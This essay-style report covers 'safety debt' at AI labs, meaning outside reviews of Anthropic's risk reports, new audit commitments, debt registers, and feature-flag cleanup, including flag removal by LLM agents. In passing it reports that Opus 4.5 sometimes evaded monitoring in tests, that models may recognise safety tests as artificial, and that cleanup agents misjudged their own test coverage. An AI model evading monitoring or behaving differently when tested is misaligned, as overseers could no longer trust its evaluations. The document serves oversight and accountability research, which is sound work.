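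Labs often save time by applying evidence from one model to the next. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to have dangerous goals partly because its training and abilities resembled those of Opus 4.5. METR, which had seen private information about the differences between the models, thought they were plausibly large enough that good behaviour by Opus 4.5 gave no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. But because Opus 4.5 had sometimes evaded monitoring in preliminary tests with its written reasoning turned off, METR thought Opus 4.6 probably could too. It is reasonable to treat abilities and goals differently, because a newer model usually keeps the older one's skills, while its goals may change with its training.

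A lab can limit this problem by stating when its argument stops applying. The Opus 4.6 report listed claims that had to stay true for its conclusions to cover later models. METR wanted to restore a claim from the 2025 report that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Claude might have more chances for sabotage at a rival with weaker safeguards than at Anthropic. METR (2026) also noted that Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk of AI automating research covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still includes experience with earlier models as one of four supports for the claim that severe, unknown misalignment is very unlikely.

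Suppose a safety case depends on six claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of staying true after an update. The probability that all six remain true is $0.95^6 \approx 0.74$ after one update and $0.95^{18} \approx 0.40$ after three. A lab that knows which claims depend on the part it changed may have to retest only one or two. Technical debt hides these connections, for instance when an undeclared consumer relies on a filter's output. The lab then has to retest every claim or guess which ones are affected, and a team with a few days before a release will probably guess.

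Outside review can also arrive when the evidence is already months old. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on November 5 and assessed the models Anthropic had on July 15, just over 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, a finding that becomes less useful the longer it is delayed.

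### What outside reviewers could not check

METR is unusually open about the limits of its reviews. In 2025 it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of effective compute, which compares the scale of two models' training after accounting for better methods. The estimates helped justify applying the same conclusions to Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR had the estimates and some of the method behind them, so the obstacle seems to have been limited access rather than technical debt.

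In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR mainly criticised the methods, and raised two problems that cleaner code would not fix. First, it expected the model to recognise that some safety tests were artificial, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. Second, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey to show that the model could not replace a junior researcher. Five of the 16 participants first answered that the model could likely be made to do so within three months, or already could. After follow-up questions, none of the 16 thought so, but METR worried that the questions had put pressure on those five.

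Debt could explain one technical gap in that review. Anthropic automatically scanned training environments for any that might reward a model for seeking power, but the scan failed to run on 4% of the environments. If some were too old or too oddly built for the scan to read, that would be a clear case of debt blocking a safety check. METR did not give the cause. Anthropic's staff did a basic review of the unscanned environments and found that they did not seem more worrying than the rest.

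The terms of access also imposed limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. For the November review, Anthropic shared extensive private data, and METR had the right to disclose whether the company had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on redacted material.

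Apollo Research has had a sharper dispute with OpenAI over access. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let six Apollo evaluators spend four months investigating whether its models work against their developers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, who complained that OpenAI had reduced the investigation to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called the complaint a mischaracterisation. Either way, the dispute is about how much OpenAI will show Apollo, not about technical debt.

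METR's reviews of the Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 reports do not list technical debt as an obstacle. This is weak evidence that debt is harmless, because METR worked mostly from reports, sample data and written answers, and reviewers rarely discover code that nobody can explain without reading it. The incidents are better evidence of how debt affects verification, because Anthropic's own staff were late to discover the effects of a flag and a set of old instructions.

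### What outside checks now require

The main new check in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members that makes sure the company fixes any problems.

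The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on the deadlines reported by Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
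| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

None of these dates had passed by early December. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

Audits under the accord could cover code and configuration, because auditors are asked to assess whether controls are working. They can't determine that by reading a policy, as Anthropic's disabled classifiers show. But the four layers Mascellino lists do not include a right to inspect code or settings, so each company will presumably negotiate access with its auditor. The minimum standards could help if they require a record of which safeguards run on which traffic. Standards that require only a written description of each safeguard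 would have missed the contractors' platforms.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has legally required providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation of each model's design, training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. For the most capable models, the documentation must also explain, where applicable, how the system's software components build on one another, which is close to what a reviewer of technical debt would want to know. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could fine providers for breaches from August 2026, while providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

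These routine duties produce documents, and a complete document can still describe a filter that somebody has switched off. When the Commission decides to evaluate a model itself, the Act also allows it to request access to the model and even to source code. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models agree to update their safety reports when a change, such as further training or new tools, seriously undermines their stated reasons for accepting the risk. To do this, they have to notice that the change affects those reasons.

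Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, have the best chance of finding such problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the controls and procedures around a model, including whether monitoring covers every place the lab uses it, as on the model itself. An evaluator who tests only the final model cannot check this. Anthropic and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, have pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. OpenAI signed its first agreements, with four organisations including Apollo and METR, on November 16 and presented them as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

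## How can a lab track and repay this debt?

Engineers often know about a gap in a system's safety when they create it, so a lab can record it before anyone forgets. Researchers have proposed registers for this purpose, but as of early December 2026, no AI lab appears to have published one or any results from using one. There is more evidence for narrower measures, such as deleting old switches automatically, but most of it comes from companies that don't train large AI models.

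### Safety debt in a drone project

Before the current race between AI labs, Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser (2018) used the term "safety debt" in *Discovering, Analyzing, and Managing Safety Stories in Agile Projects* for safety work that a team postpones in order to release something that works. Their team at the University of Notre Dame was building Dronology, a system for controlling drones in emergencies. It was meant to fly up to 50 drones at once and keep them at least 3 metres apart. Early versions could fly several drones together, but reliable collision avoidance took much longer to develop, so the team temporarily banned overlapping flight routes so that field tests could continue.

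The team worked in sprints, short periods of planned work. At the end of each sprint, it checked which safety requirements were still open and decided whether the system was safe to release. If a feature was ready before its safety requirements were met, the team could still test it under restrictions. A "Safety Master" had the final say, so that deadlines would not take priority over safety.

The team also recorded temporary measures in its safety case. During one test, a new operator took manual control of a drone with the throttle in its lowest position, and the drone fell 30 metres and broke. The team had no good permanent solution, so it trained operators to check the throttle. It added the training to the safety case as a short-term measure, so later readers could see that this part of the argument depended on operators remembering to check.

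This was one project, and the team judged its own method. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser had not tested it on anyone else's system.

### AI safety debt and debt cards

Wallich and Douglas (2026), in *We Must Proactively Address AI Safety Debt*, define AI safety debt as the cost of closing the accumulated gaps between a system's actual safety approach and the one it needs. They argue that this debt is growing quickly because developers in a hurry often choose safety measures that will not work on more advanced and less transparent models.

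Suppose a lab monitors its agents by reading their written reasoning, and expects the next model's reasoning to be less reliable. The principal is the work of developing a monitor that doesn't depend on the reasoning. The interest is the staff time spent on extra checks until that monitor is ready. The exposure is the harm the agents could do unnoticed in the meantime. If the lab gives the agents access to more of its systems, the exposure grows even though the principal and interest stay the same.

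Wallich and Douglas give four reasons why this debt is harder to manage than ordinary technical debt. First, models' abilities and uses change unpredictably, so a measure that is adequate in March may not be adequate in June. Second, closing a gap may require solving an open scientific problem, in which case nobody can estimate how much work it will take. Third, the harm falls largely on third parties, whereas a slow test suite mainly affects the engineers who could fix it. Fourth, attackers or the AI systems themselves may look for the gaps and exploit them, so a fault that would affect one request in a million by chance can affect every request from somebody who has found it.

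One proposal is for labs to keep an AI safety debt register made up of "debt cards". Each card connects a safety claim with the evidence for it and the organisation's decision about any gap. The register would let managers add up the gaps that separate teams had found and see in advance which evidence was likely to go out of date. It would also let engineers record how unsure they were, which a pass or fail result doesn't.

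Labs have described only partial ways to track this debt. An OpenAI team that built a product with Codex kept a list of known technical debt, and Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 listed claims that had to stay true for its conclusions to cover later models. Neither list is known to link each gap to its evidence, an owner and a decision.

### A card for Anthropic's workaround

Anthropic's workaround of December 2024, which stopped its code from dropping the most probable token, is a useful test of the idea because the company has published what happened next. The card below is an exercise in hindsight. It divides the claim, evidence and decision into six fields:

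| Field | What engineers could have written in December 2024 | What they learned later |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sampling never drops the most probable token | The claim was false without the workaround |
| Gap | The TPU code sometimes drops it at temperature zero, cause unknown | There were two causes: mismatched precision and a faulty approximate top-k |
| Evidence | The workaround stops the known failure | It was also hiding the second fault |
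| When to check again | After any change to the sampling code, compiler or chips | The August 2025 rewrite changed the sampling code |
| Exposure | Answers from models running on TPUs | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Decision | Keep the workaround, name an owner and set a condition for removing it | Engineers removed it after fixing the precision problem |

The engineers could have filled in the card's entries for the claim, the evidence, the decision and the time of the next check straight away. They knew only the symptom of the gap and could only guess at the exposure. They could not have learned about the second fault from any card.

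The most important part of the card would have been the condition for removing the workaround. A condition such as "remove when we find the root cause" would have allowed exactly what the engineers did in August. It would have been better to require a particular behaviour, for example that the most probable token is never dropped in any configuration Anthropic uses when the workaround is switched off. The engineers would then have had to test for this even after they thought they understood the problem.

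A second card could have covered the approximate top-k operation, which Anthropic used because the exact version was too slow. The card could have required timing the exact version again every three months, which might have shown before the incident that it had become fast enough.

A simple comparison of times can help a lab decide whether it can safely leave a gap open. The lab must be able to notice the problem and respond before it does harm:

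$$T_{\text{harm}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

The faulty code went live on August 25 or 26, and Anthropic reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4, so detection and response together took nine or ten days. For Opus 3, where the fault was only suspected, they took 17 or 18 days. A bad answer reaches a user within seconds, so the workaround clearly fails the test. It would pass only for harms that take weeks to develop.

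Nobody could have known those durations in December 2024, but the engineers could have asked how they would notice if the fault came back. "Users will complain" would have been a worrying answer. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working code from broken code more reliably, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems. These changes should help it detect faults sooner, but they don't protect the first users who get a bad answer. When harm is this quick, the lab has to find the fault before release.

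### Owners and expiry dates

A lab can give each workaround an owner and an expiry date without adopting a full register. The best evidence on how this works comes from feature flags, which let a company turn part of a program on or off without releasing new code. Most flags are meant to be temporary.

When the developers of Google's Chrome browser introduced owners and expiry dates for its experimental flags, the flags page had about 600 entries, many of them obsolete. *Chrome Flag Ownership*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, gave teams about six months to claim their flags. After that, the developers would lock any flag without an owner at its default value and remove it from the page, so some cleanup would happen even if a team did nothing.

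Chromium's *Flag Expiry* describes removing expired flags in stages. Developers first hide the flag but leave a temporary way to restore it. Two versions later they remove that option, and managers file bug reports for the flag's owners to delete the code behind it. The delay is a simple way to discover undeclared consumers, because anyone who still relies on the flag has time to say so. But the old code stays in the browser until an owner acts on the bug report. Chromium also lets teams keep some debugging controls permanently, but asks them to do so sparingly.

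Even this register went out of date. In January 2026, Ambard (*Cleanup abandoned flags*) found that the ownership file still listed about 170 expired flags that no longer existed.

The expiry date on a safety workaround should start a review instead of switching the workaround off. Automatically deleting Anthropic's workaround after six months would have exposed the top-k fault in June 2025, before the engineers had explained the original problem.

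Tërnava (2026), in *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems*, measured how long flags last in two large open-source systems. One was Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, and the other was GitLab, a platform for software development:

| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
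| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Active flags older than any flag already removed | 8 | 25 |

Kubernetes developers write next to a flag the version in which it should be removed, yet their flags last about four times as long as GitLab's. This doesn't show that the notes are useless, because Kubernetes releases new versions less often, and the median flag in both projects lasted about six releases. With only two projects, the study can't show whether flags would last even longer without the notes.

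The table also overstates the share of flags that Kubernetes removes. The Kubernetes counts include about 210 flags that developers only reordered or rewrote, which the method recorded as both removed and added. Without them, the share removed falls from 74% to roughly 60%.

### Removing old flags automatically

The ride-hailing company Uber built a tool called Piranha to delete flags that had served their purpose. Piranha replaces each check of a flag with the flag's final value, then deletes the code that can no longer run and the tests for it. Uber ran Piranha every week on flags that nobody had changed for a set period, such as eight weeks (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, *Introducing Piranha*, 2020). Piranha sent each proposed deletion to the flag's author, and a second program reminded authors who did not respond. By March 2020, Uber had removed about 2,000 flags this way.

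Between December 2017 and May 2019, Piranha proposed deletions for 1,381 flags, or 17% of Uber's total. More than 85% of the proposals compiled and passed their tests, and developers accepted 65% without editing them. Results varied by programming language: InfoQ (2020) reported that over 99% of the Objective-C proposals passed the tests and developers dealt with almost 95% of them, while about 71% of the Java proposals passed and developers dealt with only around 55%. InfoQ suggested that the Java proposals needed more manual work.

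Uber's engineers also struggled to tell which flags were obsolete. Some flags that were on for everyone served as emergency off-switches in case a minor feature crashed the whole app. An off-switch for a dangerous AI feature would look like a stale flag, because its setting might not change for years. A lab that automated its cleanup would need to mark such switches as permanent. Uber had trouble finding the flags' owners as well, because the engineers who wrote them had changed teams or left.

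Newer systems use language models for the same work. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) describes a central system that can list every flag at Google whose value has not changed for a long time. Developers had to delete the related code by hand, which took so much time that Google decided to use AI.

Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, report that DoorDash, a food delivery company, had more than 56,000 flags, of which 1,659 were stale in May 2026. Developers were adding about 2,300 flags a month. Uber's approach did not suit DoorDash's code, where a flag's name, the code that reads it and the code that depends on it were in different files.

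DoorDash's system works in four steps:

1. An AI agent looks up the flag's value in the live product, which may differ from the default written in the code.
2. An engineer confirms that this is the value to keep.
3. A second agent deletes the flag and everything that depended on it, runs the tests and opens a pull request.
4. DoorDash's usual automatic checks run, and an engineer reviews the change.

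Engineers accepted 31 of 50 removals immediately and another 14 after small revisions. They had to take over the remaining five, in which the agent had missed one or two links in a long chain of code. Chandratre and Datar saw no bugs caused by any of the 50 changes.

The average removal took 13.8 minutes and cost $4.79, while a person would need an estimated one to two hours. If the whole backlog were similar, agents could go through it for about $8,000, while people would need between 1,700 and 3,300 hours. These figures leave out the time engineers spend confirming values and reviewing changes. DoorDash evaluated its own system and ran each removal only once, but the saving is large enough that a fairer count would probably still show it.

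### Comparing old and new behaviour

A stale flag is easy to remove because somebody has already decided which behaviour to keep. Before removing a workaround, engineers have to find out what it does. They can run the system with and without it on the same requests and compare the results. Open-source developers rarely add tests when they remove an admitted shortcut, so many would have to change their habits.

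The number of requests matters. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ comparisons is

$$1 - 0.9999^n$$

which reaches 95% at about 30,000 comparisons. A few hundred would almost certainly miss it. For the token fault, the comparisons would also have had to cover different batch sizes and models.

Engineers can also leave the workaround running after they fix the supposed root cause, and count how often it still changes a result. If the count doesn't fall to zero, the workaround is doing something that nobody has explained. This method might have revealed the top-k fault, but that fault was so sensitive to the surrounding code that adding the counter could have made it disappear.

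No published study seems to have measured how many incidents such comparisons prevent. They are still worth doing for any workaround that protects users, because running the same requests twice usually takes much less effort than investigating an incident.

### Time for repairs and limits on releases

A lab has to set aside time for this work. The OpenAI team that built a product with Codex initially spent every Friday on cleanup. The drone team reserved more. Cleland-Huang and Vierhauser planned three sprints for a public demonstration of river rescue, with 42 points of effort for development and 48 for testing. They also filled the last sprint with optional features, so that they could drop some if a new hazard appeared. A new hazard did appear, because the take-off area by the river was so narrow that a slightly inaccurate landing could put a drone in the water.

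A small reserve can be enough if a team uses it regularly. GitLab added about 55.5 flags a month and removed 49, so it needed to remove 6.5 more each month to stop the total from growing. At DoorDash's estimate of one to two hours per flag, that would take about 7 to 13 hours a month for a program with nearly 5 million lines of code. The remaining flags may be harder to remove than average, but even three times as much work would be manageable. Some developers prefer a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which nobody may add a flag without removing another.

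A reserve is easy to cancel before a launch, so some companies also set limits that stop new releases. Google's version is the error budget. If a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed and handles 10 million requests in four weeks, its error budget is 10,000 failures. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that exceeds its budget halts all changes except urgent and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The policy gives engineers permission to work on reliability instead of features and is not meant as a punishment.

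Google Cloud gives a hypothetical example of a similar rule, in which half of a service's requests fail for an hour. If the engineers still don't know why after a week, they pause new features until the outage is more than 30 days old, and more of their colleagues join the investigation.

An error budget would not have helped with Anthropic's workaround before August 2025, because a masked fault produces no failures to count. A rule for safety debt would have to limit unproven claims as well as visible failures. For instance, a lab could give its agents no new tools while any card about monitoring them was overdue. The rule should count only overdue cards, because a limit on the total would discourage engineers from reporting new gaps. Labs sometimes stop a release on safety grounds, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but that decision followed a bad test result rather than unfinished work.

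### Objections to keeping accounts

**Better evaluations matter more than a register**, which can't detect faults. Anthropic responded to its three bugs by improving its tests, not its records. Research on AI technical debt also suggests this. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* drew 34 guidelines from 60 studies, 26 on security and eight on safety. It mostly highlights technical examples, such as monitoring a model's behaviour for drift or training it to resist attacks.

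If a lab could make only one improvement, better tests would usually be the right choice. But a test finds problems only where somebody runs it. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not run on its contractors' platforms for nearly a year, and better filters would have made no difference. A card that required someone to confirm where the filters were running might have helped. Writing cards also takes much less work than building evaluations, so a lab can usually do both.

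**Registers turn into paperwork.** Chrome's 170 leftover entries show that this risk is serious. Reliability targets can fail in the same way. Google's *Implementing SLOs* warns that a target is "without teeth" unless the organisation has agreed to base decisions on it. A debt register that nobody consults before a release could even do harm by making managers and outside reviewers think that someone was dealing with the gaps.

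A lab can address this by keeping the register short and connecting it to decisions that people have to make anyway. The drone team's experience suggests that this is feasible. Six people spent about two and a half hours listing 66 possible hazards for the river demonstration, or about 15 person-hours in total. They left most of these to preflight checklists or to outsiders such as the police, and kept only 12 for the development team. A lab's systems are far larger, but it could begin by tracking only the workarounds that protect users.

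Making labs liable for the harm they cause would help with one of the four difficulties, because labs would bear costs that now fall on third parties. They would then have a financial reason to find and repair their own gaps, and regulators would not need to tell them how. But a company can't respond to an incentive to fix something it has forgotten about. Knight Capital already stood to lose heavily from its own mistakes, and it still left the old code on its servers.

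Liability could also discourage written records. A card that describes a known gap might be strong evidence against the lab in court, so lawyers might advise engineers not to write it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by treating a well-kept register as evidence of reasonable care.

**Future AI systems will repay the debt.** DoorDash's results are good evidence for this, especially since its agents used Claude Opus 4.6 and newer models would probably do better. Waiting can be sensible when the principal is falling. Suppose a repair takes 20 days of work now but will take only 5 days in a year, and leaving the gap open causes one day of extra work a month. Waiting takes 12 + 5 = 17 days, so the lab saves three days. But if the lab counts the exposure as another two days a month, waiting takes the equivalent of 41 days, and the lab should make the repair now.

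However, better agents can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down. They may solve some of the open research problems, but a lab can't predict when. Agents also create debt as they write more code, so the backlog may grow even as each repair gets quicker.

Safety code raises a further difficulty because agents would be repairing systems that restrict or monitor agents. DoorDash told its agents to cover at least 95% of the lines they changed with tests. The agents sometimes misjudged their coverage, and a separate automatic check caught the six cases that fell short. Chandratre and Datar therefore recommend fixed checks that don't depend on the agent's own assessment. A lab that plans to leave repairs to future agents would need such checks for its safeguards, and a record of what each safeguard is supposed to do.
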